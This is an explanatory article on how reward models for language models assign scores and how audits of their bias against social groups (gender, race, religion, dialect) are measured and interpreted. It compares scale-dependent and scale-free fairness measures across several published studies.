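A reward model uses one network for all prompts, so it doesn't pick a random constant for each prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) tested whether the levels that reward models learn are informative. Six open reward models scored 1,512 responses to 378 prompts, and people had rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The 30% of responses that each model scored highest across all prompts had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

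They then subtracted from each score the model's average score for a separate set of reference responses to the same prompt. This removes *c*(*x*) without changing the ranking within each prompt. The selected responses got worse for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points, so the levels had carried some information about quality. The loss was largest for a Skywork model trained only on choices, which do not determine the levels. Part of the loss may come from the subtraction itself, because the reference responses were two to three times as long as the rated ones, and the loss varied with which language model wrote the reference responses.

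The levels also reflect much that human ratings don't. On a second set of prompts, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores but almost none of the variation in human ratings. A score gap between groups that use different prompts could therefore just as easily reflect something about the prompts that raters didn't care about as a difference in quality.

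### Scores from direct preference optimisation

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a language model on people's choices directly. The trained model then implies a preference score for any response:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

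The first term compares the probability of the response under the trained model, π, with its probability under the starting model, π<sub>ref</sub>. The constant β controls how far training may move the model from π<sub>ref</sub>. *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which takes too much computation to calculate in practice.

Because *Z*(*x*) depends only on the prompt, it cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt, just as *c*(*x*) does. Researchers who use such a model as a scorer therefore drop the second term. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent functions predict the same choices and lead to the same ideal language model. Dropping the term selects the one function in each equivalent set for which *Z*(*x*) equals 1 on every prompt. This choice is mathematically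 convenient, but the resulting scores don't show whether the responses to one prompt are better than those to another.

The remaining score measures how much more likely training made a response. If β is 0.1 and training made a response 20 times as likely, the score is 0.3. An excellent answer that the starting model already gave most of the time can't become much more likely, so it scores near zero. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used these implied scores for 11 of the 24 models in their comparison of bias with benchmark performance.

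### When a difference is in log-odds

The Bradley-Terry formula can also be written the other way round:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds that a person prefers the first response. Training does fix this scale. Doubling every score would turn a difference of 0.3 into 0.6 and raise the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response from 57% to 65%, which would fit people's choices worse if 57% was right. So a difference between two scores is in log-odds if the model was trained with this formula alone and nobody rescaled its scores afterwards.

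Many reward models don't meet that condition. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained ArmoRM to predict ratings of 19 qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. A second network sets the weight of each quality based on the prompt. To train that network on choices between responses, they multiplied the scores by an adjustable factor that started at 100, but the final score leaves the factor out. If the factor stayed near 100, a score difference of 0.01 means log-odds of about 1, or a 73% preference. Treating 0.01 itself as the log-odds would give 50.2%.

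Reward models can score responses on very different scales. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, reports typical differences between two responses of 4 to 10 points for a Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Multiplying ArmoRM's differences by 100 gives 2 to 10, so most of the contrast may come from the units.

In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's test, the average absolute gap between the scores for the female and male versions of each occupation was about 27 points for a model called Eurus and 0.002 for ArmoRM. If the scores were log-odds, a gap of 27 would mean odds of about 500 billion to one that people prefer one pronoun to the other. Ghazaryan and Dönmez reasonably treat the contrast between the two models as a difference in scale, and don't compare score differences across models.

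Even when scores are true log-odds, equal gaps in score don't mean equal gaps in quality. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give the example of one response that beats a reference response 99% of the time and another that beats it 99.9% of the time. If the reference is already good, a reader would hardly notice the improvement. Yet it adds 2.3 points to the score, as much as going from a 50% win rate to 91%. Averaging score gaps gives both improvements equal weight.

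The same paper makes single scores easier to interpret by subtracting the score of a reference response to the same prompt. This cancels the unknown *c*(*x*) and leaves the log-odds that the response beats the reference. For harmlessness, the reference was a refusal such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, the paper used a reference score that only about 15% of the starting model's responses to the prompt would beat. The meaning of the result depends on the reference, since beating a refusal is very different from beating a good answer.

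### Dividing the gap by the average score

Song and colleagues wanted to compare bias across eight reward models with different scales. As described earlier, each model scored 2,000 abstracts from each of eight academic fields. For each model, they took the difference between the highest and lowest field averages and divided it by the overall average:

$$\text{normalised gap} = \frac{\text{highest field average} - \text{lowest field average}}{\text{overall average}}$$

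They also calculated an F-statistic, which compares the variation between fields with the variation within them. A value near 1 means the fields differ no more than expected by chance. The F-statistic grows with the number of abstracts, so the table also shows it converted into the share of all variation in scores that lies between fields. The last column gives each model's rank on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests how often reward models prefer the better of two responses.

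| Reward model | Normalised gap | F-statistic | Variation between fields | RewardBench rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 9.78% | 70 | 3% | 2 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 12.49% | 428 | 16% | 1 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 39.53% | 156 | 6% | 16 |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 82.09% | 135 | 6% | 8 |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 87.46% | 518 | 18% | 23 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 110.63% | 270 | 11% | 22 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | -111.52% | 233 | 9% | 12 |
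| Tulu-v2.5-13B | 262.89% | 385 | 14% | 19 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the best reward models are also the fairest, because the top two on RewardBench have the smallest normalised gaps. ArmoRM has the smallest normalised gap and the smallest F-statistic, but Nemotron has the second-smallest gap and the second-largest F-statistic.

The normalised gap is the less reliable of the two, because it depends on where a model's scores are centred. If two groups average 1.0 and 1.2, the gap is 0.2 and the overall average is 1.1, so the normalised gap is 18%. Adding 10 to every score lowers it to 1.8%, while subtracting 1 instead raises it to 200%. All three versions predict the same choices under the Bradley-Terry formula, so the normalised gap gives three levels of unfairness for what is in effect one reward model.

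This also explains the negative value for FsfairX. The highest average minus the lowest can't be negative, so the overall average must be negative. Subtracting 2 from every score in the example would give a normalised gap of -22%, which makes no sense as an amount of bias.

Dividing by the average solves the problem of differing scales that Song and colleagues set out to address. If one model's scores are all ten times another's, both get the same normalised gap. But dividing also makes the gap depend on the zero point of the scores, which the training data doesn't fix.

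The two models with the smallest normalised gaps, Nemotron and ArmoRM, were also trained differently from a standard reward model. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), Nemotron learned to predict people's ratings of five attributes of a response. Predicting ratings fixes the overall level of a model's scores, because the model loses accuracy if they are too high or too low overall. A model that predicts good ratings for competent abstracts will have an average score well above zero, which makes the normalised gap small. ArmoRM also starts from predicted ratings, but its weighting network learned from choices, so the level of its final scores is less firmly fixed. The training method could therefore explain some of the apparent link between benchmark rank and fairness.

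Adding 10 to every score or multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change the F-statistic. But each abstract has its own prompt, which contains the paper's title, and adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt could create or remove a difference between fields. For the models trained only on choices, we can't rule out such an effect from the scores alone.

### What the abstracts can show

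Even with a better measure, the results would show bias only if the abstracts were equally good in every field. Being written by experts doesn't guarantee that, and arXiv, the website they come from, doesn't require peer review.

Two equally good abstracts might get different scores because two of the five attributes that Nemotron predicts are complexity and verbosity, which can differ between abstracts of the same quality.

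NVIDIA interpreted a similar gap differently. It had one language model answer synthetic prompts and prompts from real users, then scored the answers with Nemotron. The answers to synthetic prompts scored higher for helpfulness on average, and NVIDIA concluded that the real prompts were harder. That is plausible, and it is also plausible that some paper titles make it harder to write an abstract that looks helpful.

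The scorers' rankings of the fields also differed. Eurus's ranking was nearly the reverse of Nemotron's, with a correlation of -0.74. Five other models' rankings agreed closely with Nemotron's, but three of those models came from overlapping groups of researchers. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of an industry-wide bias than agreement among five independently developed models would be.

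It's also doubtful that academic fields can stand in for demographic groups. Song and colleagues count occupation as a social identity, and they used it because no company had published user prompts with demographic data. But economists and physicists differ mainly in what they write about. A reward model could favour physics abstracts and treat men and women identically, or the reverse. The prompts also all make the same request with a different title, so the test doesn't capture how questions vary between groups, which was the main argument for comparing group averages.

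### Measures that don't depend on the scale

Researchers have several better ways to report a gap. Each stays the same under some changes to the scores, and each leaves something out.

The log-odds of preference counts how often a scorer ranks one variant above the other across many matched pairs:

$$\text{log-odds of preference} = \log \frac{\text{share of pairs where variant A scores higher}}{\text{share of pairs where variant B scores higher}}$$

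If the male version scores higher in 73% of pairs, the result is log(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. The result depends only on which version in each pair scores higher, so shifting or stretching the scale has no effect. Ghazaryan and Dönmez therefore use this measure to compare models.

The log-odds of preference is calculated from the number of pairs each version wins, so it measures how consistent a preference is, not how large. The log-odds in the Bradley-Terry formula is instead the difference between two scores. Suppose a reward model trained by that formula alone scores the "he" version 0.01 points above the "she" version in all 240 pairs. The model predicts that people would choose the "he" version about 50.2% of the time, which is almost no preference. But the "he" version wins every pair, so the log-odds of preference is infinite unless the researcher caps it.

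Tiny score differences can also be unstable. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez rescored the same texts in batches of a different size, 2% to 20% of the pronoun comparisons changed direction, depending on the model. A small log-odds of preference could therefore come from rounding errors.

The standardised effect size keeps the size of the gap:

$$d = \frac{\text{average for group 1} - \text{average for group 2}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

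The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. If the averages are 1.2 and 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, *d* is 0.4. Adding 10 to every score or multiplying every score by 10 doesn't change *d*.

But *d* depends on which texts the researcher includes. If average scores differ widely between prompts, the standard deviation grows and *d* shrinks. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that 34% to 64% of the variation lay between prompts. At those proportions, a gap of 0.5 standard deviations measured against the spread within each prompt would be only 0.41 to 0.30 measured against the total spread. For matched pairs, it makes more sense to divide by the spread within prompts, and researchers should always report which spread they used.

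Accuracy by group is how often the reward model ranks the response people preferred above the one they rejected, calculated separately for each group. It also depends only on order within a prompt, so no change of scale affects it. But it treats people's choices as correct. If annotators were prejudiced against a group, a model that copied them perfectly would have 100% accuracy for every group. Accuracy can also differ between groups without bias, because one group's pairs may be harder to judge.

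Choi and colleagues instead compare the average predicted probability of the preferred response. This accounts for the strength of each preference, but it also makes the result depend on the reward model's scale again. A difference of 0.3 gives a probability of 57%, but on a scale ten times as large the same difference becomes 3 and gives 95%. If a researcher put ArmoRM's raw differences of 0.02 to 0.10 into the formula, every probability would be between 50.5% and 52.5%, and the groups would look almost equal however the model treated them.

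| Measure | Add one constant to every score | Add a different constant for each prompt | Multiply every score | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score gap | No effect | Changes it, unless each pair shares a prompt | Changes it | Whether the gap is large for that model |
| Gap divided by average | Changes it | Changes it | No effect | The direction of the gap |
| Log-odds of preference | No effect | No effect if each pair shares a prompt | No effect | The size of each difference |
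| Standardised effect size | No effect | Changes it, unless based only on differences within prompts | No effect | The original units |
| Accuracy by group | No effect | No effect | No effect | Differences in level, and errors in people's choices |
| Average predicted probability | No effect | No effect | Changes it | Differences in level, and errors in people's choices |

For some purposes, score levels matter even if nobody can interpret them. A developer may score responses to thousands of prompts and keep only the top 30% as training data. If responses to prompts about women tend to score lower, fewer of them will be kept, whatever the reason. The relevant measure is then the share of each group's responses that pass the cutoff.

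Accuracy within prompts could miss this problem. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained two versions of a small reward model that differed only in whether they learned each prompt's average rating. The version that learned the averages was slightly worse at picking the better of two responses to the same prompt (75.3% compared with 76.1%). But when each version selected the top 30% of responses across all prompts, the responses selected by the version that learned the averages had ratings 0.12 points higher.

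## What audits of reward models have found about social groups

A preference score is hard to interpret on its own, so most audits of reward models count how often one response scores higher than another. These audits have found large biases, but which group a model favours depends on its training data, the wording of the prompt and the type of test.

### Adding "I am a woman" to a response

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, tested how opening a response with a statement of identity affects its ranking. They put "I am a woman." in front of one copy of an answer and "I am a man." in front of another, then recorded which copy the reward model ranked higher. An unbiased model should rank each copy first about half the time.

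They looked closely at one reward model, which they built on the language model Llama 2 7B and trained on answers from Reddit's legal advice forum, using upvotes as the record of preferences. The model ranked the "woman" copy above the "man" copy for 90% of answers, and above a copy with no added statement for 99%. It ranked the "I am black." copy above the "I am white." copy for 79%.

Like the log-odds of preference, these win rates don't measure how strong a preference is. So Kumar and colleagues also took pairs of different answers, added a statement to one or both, and checked how often the model still ranked the better answer first. Without the statements, the model ranked the better answer first 79% of the time.

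| Added to the better answer | Added to the worse answer | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "I am a woman." | -18.0 |
| "I am a man." | "I am a woman." | -9.2 |
| "I am a woman." | "I am a man." | +5.8 |
| Nothing | "I am black." | -15.2 |
| "I am white." | "I am black." | -10.2 |
| "I am black." | "I am white." | +7.2 |

The rows where both answers open with a statement give the best estimate of the effect of gender or race, because in the other rows the model may also be reacting to the fact that only one answer opens with an irrelevant sentence. Swapping "man" and "woman" moved accuracy by 15 points. On a forum about human resources, putting "man" on the better answer and "woman" on the worse one cut a model's accuracy to 47%, slightly worse than guessing.

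Kumar and colleagues found the same preference for "woman" in models trained on all four Reddit forums they tried. Models trained on Anthropic's preference data, in which language models wrote the responses, instead usually ranked the copy with no statement highest, and tended to rank "I am white." above "I am black." An AI assistant that claims to be a woman is saying something false, so a penalty for any such statement makes some sense, but that doesn't explain why the penalty was larger for "black" than for "white".

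The preference data probably causes most of this bias. Before training on the Reddit data, the underlying language models had different leanings. For example, Flan-T5-Large favoured "white" over "hispanic", and Falcon-7B did the opposite. After training, they all leaned towards "woman" and "black". Perhaps forum users upvote answers based on personal experience, and people who write such answers more often mention who they are. That would explain why even "I am a man." scored higher than no statement at all, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

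The size of these effects may not carry over to other reward models, because the models in this study read both answers together, while most reward models score one response at a time. The statements also describe the writer, as in "I am a woman," so the results may not apply to text about someone else, such as a news item about a chief executive.

The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each training example, added random identity statements to the answers and kept the original choice as the correct one. A model trained on these copies was much less affected by the statements and about as accurate as before. Training with statements about race also reduced the effect of statements about gender, though by less.

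### Whose preferences the scores match

A reward model could ignore every mention of gender and still rank responses as men would rather than as women would. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, looked for this problem using PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the responses. For each of nine reward models, they calculated how often the model ranked a pair of responses the same way as the person who rated them, then took the difference between the highest and lowest groups' agreement rates.

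The table shows the range of these gaps across the nine models. The last column gives the number of people in the smallest group that Li and colleagues compared.

| Attribute | Gap in agreement (points) | People in smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.8 to 5.6 | 20 |
| Age | 1.0 to 5.4 | 95 |
| Employment | 1.3 to 5.3 | 43 |
| Marital status | 2.0 to 7.3 | 21 |
| Education | 2.5 to 6.0 | 3 |
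| Location | 2.7 to 8.1 | 43 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 to 8.4 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2 to 11.1 | 5 |
| Religion | 7.8 to 16.1 | 3 |

Li and colleagues consider religion, ethnicity and location the most serious cases. The evidence for religion is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. The three Sikh participants rated responses in only 52 exchanges. If each exchange gave two independent comparisons, the group's agreement rate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Measuring the gap between the highest and lowest of ten groups also favors groups whose rates are extreme by chance.

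The evidence for location is better, because every group had at least 43 people and the differences were statistically significant for eight of the nine models. But the significance tests probably overstate the strength of this evidence, because they pool all the comparisons even though each person took part in about 19 exchanges and would tend to agree or disagree with the model consistently.

Participants also held their own conversations, so the groups rated different responses. If people in one region asked about more contested subjects, the reward model could agree with them less often without treating them any differently. Some gap may also be unavoidable, because a single score can't fully satisfy people who want different things. In PRISM's survey, for example, Black and African participants tended to rate creativity, diversity and personalisation as more important than other participants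 did.

Li and colleagues also had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as if they belonged to a particular group, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers written as a woman averaged -5.47, as a man -5.57 and as a non-binary person -6.02. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged -6.33, as a Christian -6.94, as a Muslim -7.08 and as a Buddhist -7.23.

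The audit concludes that the reward model favours some groups' perspectives, but a language model wrote the answers by imitating each group. If it imitates Buddhists clumsily, a fair reward model should give those answers lower scores. Even the non-religious answers scored lower than the non-binary ones, so asking a model to answer from a religious or non-religious standpoint may also change the text, and by more than the choice of group does.

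A check on a second dataset also gives weaker support for a geographic bias than Li and colleagues suggest. They scored statements on civic issues from several countries and found higher averages for Italy and Germany than for Australia and Canada. But Canada came second from last, whereas answers written as a North American had scored among the highest in the first experiment.

As a remedy, they proposed training reward models to give similar scores to answers from different groups, while limiting how far the models could change. They tested this on two models. For the larger one, the average squared difference between paired scores fell from 2.67 to 0.45. Multiplying every score by 0.41 would achieve the same reduction without changing any rankings, so the reduction alone doesn't show that the model became fairer.

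The average gap in agreement also fell, from 5.5 to 3.1 points, which rescaling can't explain. But the model's average benchmark score dropped from about 91 to 82. Random rankings would show no gap, so some of the reduction may reflect a worse reward model.

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven older reward models with American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 questions, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, as if the model were a population of respondents. The match with a group's real answers is

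$$\text{match} = 1 - \frac{\text{distance between the two sets of percentages}}{\text{largest possible distance}}$$

averaged over the questions. A match of 1 means that the percentages are identical.

On PRISM, which Elle also used, the match with all participants ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 depending on the reward model. These figures depend partly on the scale of each model's scores. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on a question with two answers, and a reward model's scores for the answers differ by 0.4. Converting the scores to percentages gives 60% and 40%, a perfect match. If another model ranks the answers in the same order but its scores are ten times as large, the conversion gives 98% and 2%, and the match falls to 0.62.

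Elle puts more weight on which groups each model matched best. The order of the groups was similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. People from the American South and people with less formal education were among the best matched, and people with strong political views were among the worst.

This could mean that the models share a bias, but it could also reflect how much the members of each group agree. People with strong political views tend to agree with one another, so their answers cluster on one option. A reward model that scores every option about the same gives them all nearly equal percentages, so it will match a divided group better than a united one, whatever the group believes. Comparing each group's answers with an even split would show how much of the order this explains.

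Elle also told the models which group to represent, for example by asking for an answer as if from someone in a certain age group. This had very little effect, and most models matched the groups better without it.

### How opposite stereotypes cancel out

Stereotype tests check whether a reward model links a group with a particular trait. Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested 27 models, of which 16 were dedicated reward models and 11 were language models with implied preference scores. They used StereoSet, a benchmark that offers a stereotype, its opposite and an unrelated sentence, and took the opening sentence as the prompt. For example, one prompt introduced a Hispanic professor. One response said that he came to the country illegally, and another said that he was a legal citizen.

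The table shows the log-odds of preference for the five models studied most closely. Positive numbers mean the model more often ranked the opposite of the stereotype higher, and negative numbers mean it more often ranked the stereotype higher.

| Reward model | Overall | Gender | Profession | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-8B | -0.037 | -0.560 | -0.315 | 0.289 | 0.416 |
| ArmoRM-8B | -0.173 | -0.687 | -0.440 | 0.144 | 0.154 |
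| INF-ORM-70B | -0.101 | -0.524 | -0.435 | 0.251 | 0.258 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.373 | -0.083 | 0.094 | 0.718 | 0.693 |
| Eurus-7B | -0.213 | -0.578 | -0.420 | 0.004 | 0.310 |

Skywork ranked the opposite of the stereotype first in 36% of gender pairs, 42% of profession pairs, 57% of race pairs and 60% of religion pairs. Its overall figure of 49% is close to neutral only because the benchmark contains 976 pairs about race. Without them, the figure would be 42%.

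The figures for religion are the least certain because they come from only 78 pairs. Of the five models, only InternLM2 had a result for religion that clearly differed from zero.

The results for gender and profession are more consistent across models than those for race. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and 12 favoured occupational ones, and none significantly favoured the opposite in either category. On race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven its opposite. The models aren't fully independent, because some share an underlying language model or training data, but the gender and occupational bias is too common to be specific to one developer.

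Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that preference data has reduced racial and religious stereotyping but not stereotyping about gender and jobs. That is plausible, but the sentences in these pairs also differ in ways other than the stereotype. Accusing a professor of entering the country illegally is offensive, and safety training should teach a model to avoid it. Some stereotypes about jobs are milder and may be the more natural continuation of the text.

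A separate test supports the idea that safety training covers some harms better than others. The five models picked the safe response over the unsafe one in 91% to 96% of pairs about dangerous or private information, but in only 76% to 86% of pairs about discrimination.

In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied reward models for images and found that optimising generated images for higher scores disproportionately sexualised women and reinforced gender and racial stereotypes.

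### Two gender tests with different answers

ArmoRM had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models, ranking the stereotype first in about two-thirds of pairs. Yet it looked almost perfectly neutral on WinoGender, a set of sentences about 60 occupations, with versions of each sentence that differ only in their pronouns. Its log-odds for female over male versions were 0.033, so each version won about half the time.

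The two tests measure different things, although Ghazaryan and Dönmez treat the differing results as a disagreement about the same bias. WinoGender's main result shows whether a model favours "she" or "he" across all the sentences. A model that always preferred "she" for nurses and "he" for surgeons would follow stereotypes every time but could still score zero.

ArmoRM's average gap between the two pronouns for individual occupations was tiny, even on its own narrow scale. It seems to have largely ignored the pronouns in WinoGender's sentences while still responding to stereotyped descriptions of men and women in StereoSet. A developer who ran only WinoGender would have missed the response to stereotypes.

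Six of the 16 dedicated reward models showed no clear preference on WinoGender, but three of those six significantly favoured gender stereotypes on StereoSet. The sizes of the biases on the two tests were only weakly correlated (0.38), and that correlation could be due to chance.

ArmoRM's neutral result also depended on the wording of the prompt. The original prompt was only the start of a sentence, such as "The technician told the customer that". When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added the instruction "Complete the following sentence", ArmoRM's log-odds moved from 0.033 to -0.354, so the male version won about 59% of the time. Skywork's preference for the male version shrank from 73% to 61%. Across the five models, the instruction changed the winner in 9% to 32% of pairs.

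With the instruction, all five models ranked the version with "they" above both gendered versions, although one model's preference for it over "she" was very slight. Without the instruction, only Eurus had a strong preference for "they" over both, choosing it in 83% to 86% of pairs.

### Avoiding stereotypes by choosing irrelevant text

A reward model, like a damaged language model, can look unbiased on StereoSet because its scores depend little on what a sentence means. Elle found three reward models that ranked the stereotype, its opposite and the unrelated sentence first about equally often.

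Ghazaryan and Dönmez checked whether the models were ignoring the context by comparing each stereotype with the unrelated sentence. For the Hispanic professor, the unrelated sentence was "The knee was bruised." A model that follows the context should usually rank the stereotype higher, however unpleasant it is, because it is at least about the professor. Four of the five models did so in 87% to 95% of pairs, so their results on stereotypes don't come from ignoring the context.

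InternLM2, the model that avoided stereotypes most, ranked the irrelevant sentence first in 56% of pairs. It did so most often for race and religion, the two categories where it most favoured the opposite of the stereotype.

The unrelated sentences were about two words shorter on average, so Ghazaryan and Dönmez repeated the test with unrelated sentences of the same length. InternLM2 still favoured them. It also scored them above the opposite of the stereotype in about 52% of pairs, which suggests that offensive content in the stereotypes doesn't fully explain the preference.

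Across the 16 dedicated reward models, those that avoided stereotypes more tended to prefer the coherent sentence less strongly, with a correlation of 0.63. The clearest case was OffsetBias-8B, whose developers trained it on data designed to remove biases. It strongly favoured the opposite of racial and religious stereotypes and was balanced on WinoGender, but it ranked the irrelevant sentence above the stereotype in 69% of pairs. Ghazaryan and Dönmez predict that such a model might pick responses that don't answer the question if used for best-of-N selection, but they didn't test this.

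However, adding an instruction to continue the text with one more sentence reversed InternLM2's result. The model then ranked the coherent stereotype above the irrelevant sentence in 87% of pairs, much like the other four models. It also stopped avoiding stereotypes, ranking the opposite of the stereotype first in only 45% of pairs, down from 59% without the instruction.

The original format may explain why, because reward models learn from conversations in which a user asks for something and an assistant responds. A user who only writes that their professor is a Hispanic man hasn't asked for anything, so "He came here illegally" and "The knee was bruised" are both bizarre replies. Adding the instruction gives the model a clear task.

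In another of their tests, INF-ORM-70B ranked the morally acceptable action above the unacceptable one in 99.6% of pairs when the prompt asked for an acceptable action, but in only 39% when the prompt was a fixed question about whether an action was acceptable.

The correlation of 0.63 therefore calls for some caution. Ghazaryan and Dönmez measured it without the instruction and tried the instruction on only five of the 16 models. The trade-off between avoiding stereotypes and following the context could be real in the original format but much weaker in ordinary use. The preferences on gender, profession and race were more stable. In the five models, they kept their direction wherever they were clearly different from zero.

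### Whether better reward models are fairer

Song and colleagues concluded that the best reward models were also the fairest, but their main measure depended on where each model's scores were centred. Ghazaryan and Dönmez used measures that don't depend on this. For the 24 models that had both, they compared results on the benchmark RewardBench with those on their own tests. In the table, a positive correlation in the StereoSet rows means that higher-ranked models avoided stereotypes more.

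| Test | All 24 models | 13 dedicated reward models |
|---|---|---|
| StereoSet: race | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| StereoSet: religion | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| StereoSet: gender | -0.37 | 0.18 |
| StereoSet: all categories | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| Recognising safe, moral and ethical responses | 0.80 | 0.48 |

Among dedicated reward models, the link between higher benchmark rank and less bias on StereoSet varied by social category. It was strong for race, which accounts for 46% of the pairs and therefore weighs heavily in the overall correlation of 0.74. For gender, the correlation was 0.18 and could easily be due to chance. Benchmark rank was also unrelated to the results on WinoGender.

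Even the correlations for race and religion may not mean that a better reward model is fairer. Developers build reward models on families of language models, such as Llama 3. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared models only with others from the same family, the correlations for race and religion fell to about zero. Some families seem to produce reward models that score well on the benchmark and avoid racial stereotypes. The 24 models are spread over several families, so each comparison involves only a few models, and a weak relationship within families could still exist. But a developer choosing between two reward models built on Llama 3 has little reason to expect the higher-ranked one to avoid stereotypes more.

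The gaps in agreement that Li and colleagues found give some support to Song and colleagues' conclusion. Both studies tested the same five reward models. Averaged over all nine attributes, the gap was 4.7 points for ArmoRM, which ranked highest of the five on RewardBench, and 5.1 to 5.2 points for Eurus and FsfairX, which ranked in the middle. It was 6.4 to 6.6 points for the two lowest-ranked models. Five models are too few to settle the question, and these averages include the unreliable figures for religion.

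The evidence that larger models are fairer is weaker. Li and colleagues report this tendency but warn that the models also had different training data. Their largest model, with 27 billion parameters, had the smallest gaps for age and ethnicity but the largest for religion. A model about a quarter of its size had the smallest average gap. In Kumar and colleagues' legal advice test, the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 favoured one identity statement over another less consistently than the 7-billion-parameter version did. But the statements changed the larger version's accuracy slightly more, by an average of 5.8 points for gender and 7.7 for race, compared with 5.3 and 5.4 for the smaller version.

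## Score gaps that mix bias with quality: dialect and politics

A sentence about a nurse is equally good with "she" or "he", so researchers can treat a consistent score gap between the two versions as bias. Bias is harder to isolate for dialect and politics, because rewriting an answer in another dialect changes words and spellings throughout, and two opposing statements about taxes make different claims. Such texts can differ in quality as well as in dialect or political position, and a single score combines both differences.

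### Four parts of a score gap

The gap is a sum of four parts:

$$\text{score gap} = B + Q + F + \varepsilon$$

*B* is the scorer's direct response to the group attribute. *Q* comes from differences in quality that the scorer should reward, such as accuracy. *F* comes from differences in irrelevant features, such as length, and *ε* is noise.

Suppose a language model writes one news item about a female chief executive and another about a male one, and the item about the woman scores 0.3 points lower. The researcher sees only this total gap, which might consist of 0.05 from the pronoun, 0.2 from a missing start date and 0.1 from the item's shorter length, minus 0.05 from noise.

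It would be a mistake to treat the whole gap as bias and add 0.3 points to every item about a woman. The item with the missing date would then tie with the complete one, and a complete item about a woman would score higher than an equally good item about a man. It would also be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to quality because of the missing date and leave the scorer unchanged. Every item about a woman, including those with nothing missing, would still score 0.05 points too low.

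Some fairness measures make one of these mistakes more likely. Demographic parity can count a difference in quality as bias, while measuring a scorer's accuracy against annotators' choices can hide a prejudice that the scorer shares with them.

Collecting more choices doesn't help, as Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi showed in *BA-DPO* (2026). In their model, annotator *k* responds to a perceived score:

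$$\text{perceived score} = s + \theta_k\,\delta$$

Here *s* is the text's real quality, *δ* is 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and *θ<sub>k</sub>* is the annotator's bias. Suppose Anna's choices imply that she gives items about men an extra 0.5 points, and Ben's imply an extra 0.2. The items about men may be no better, in which case both annotators are biased, or they may be 0.2 points better, in which case Ben is unbiased and Anna's bias is 0.3. Both accounts predict the same choices, so we can tell from the choices that Anna favours items about men by 0.3 points more than Ben does, but not whether Ben is biased.

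A bias that all annotators share can have a large effect on training. Ferrara and colleagues signed responses with first names that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour some of the names. After training on these annotators' choices, a language model that had started with an even balance of names chose the favoured kind 96% of the time. Their correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift. But it assumes that the starting model's balance was right, and they say that choosing a baseline is a normative decision that can't be settled from the data.

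### Seventeen reward models and two kinds of dialect text

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested whether 17 reward models penalise African American Language (AAL). They took 1,843 prompts from RewardBench, each with a better and a worse response, and used rules to translate the prompts and responses into AAL. The first rules change the grammar, for example by dropping "is" from some sentences, and the rest change the spelling to reflect pronunciation.

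They also used 2,365 pairs written by people. Most paired a tweet in AAL with someone's rewrite of it in standard American English.

For the machine translations, every reward model preferred standard English, with standardised effect sizes (*d*) from 0.44 to 1.03. For the human-written pairs, effect sizes ran from -0.65 to 0.34, where a negative number means a preference for AAL. Six models significantly preferred standard English, nine significantly preferred AAL and two showed no clear preference. The table shows seven of the models. The last column gives the change in how often a model ranked the better response first when Mire and colleagues translated the prompts and responses into AAL.

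| Reward model | *d*, machine-translated | *d*, human-written | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 1.03 | 0.08 | -2 |
| Eurus-7B | 0.98 | 0.16 | -4 |
| GRM-llama3-8B | 0.87 | -0.26 | -4 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 0.68 | 0.25 | -5 |
| Tulu-v2.5-13B | 0.65 | -0.05 | -7 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.47 | -0.65 | -5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 0.44 | 0.34 | -6 |

A model's result on one kind of text only weakly predicts its result on the other. Across all 17 models, the correlation between the two effect sizes is only about 0.2. It should be much higher if both tests measured the same bias against AAL.

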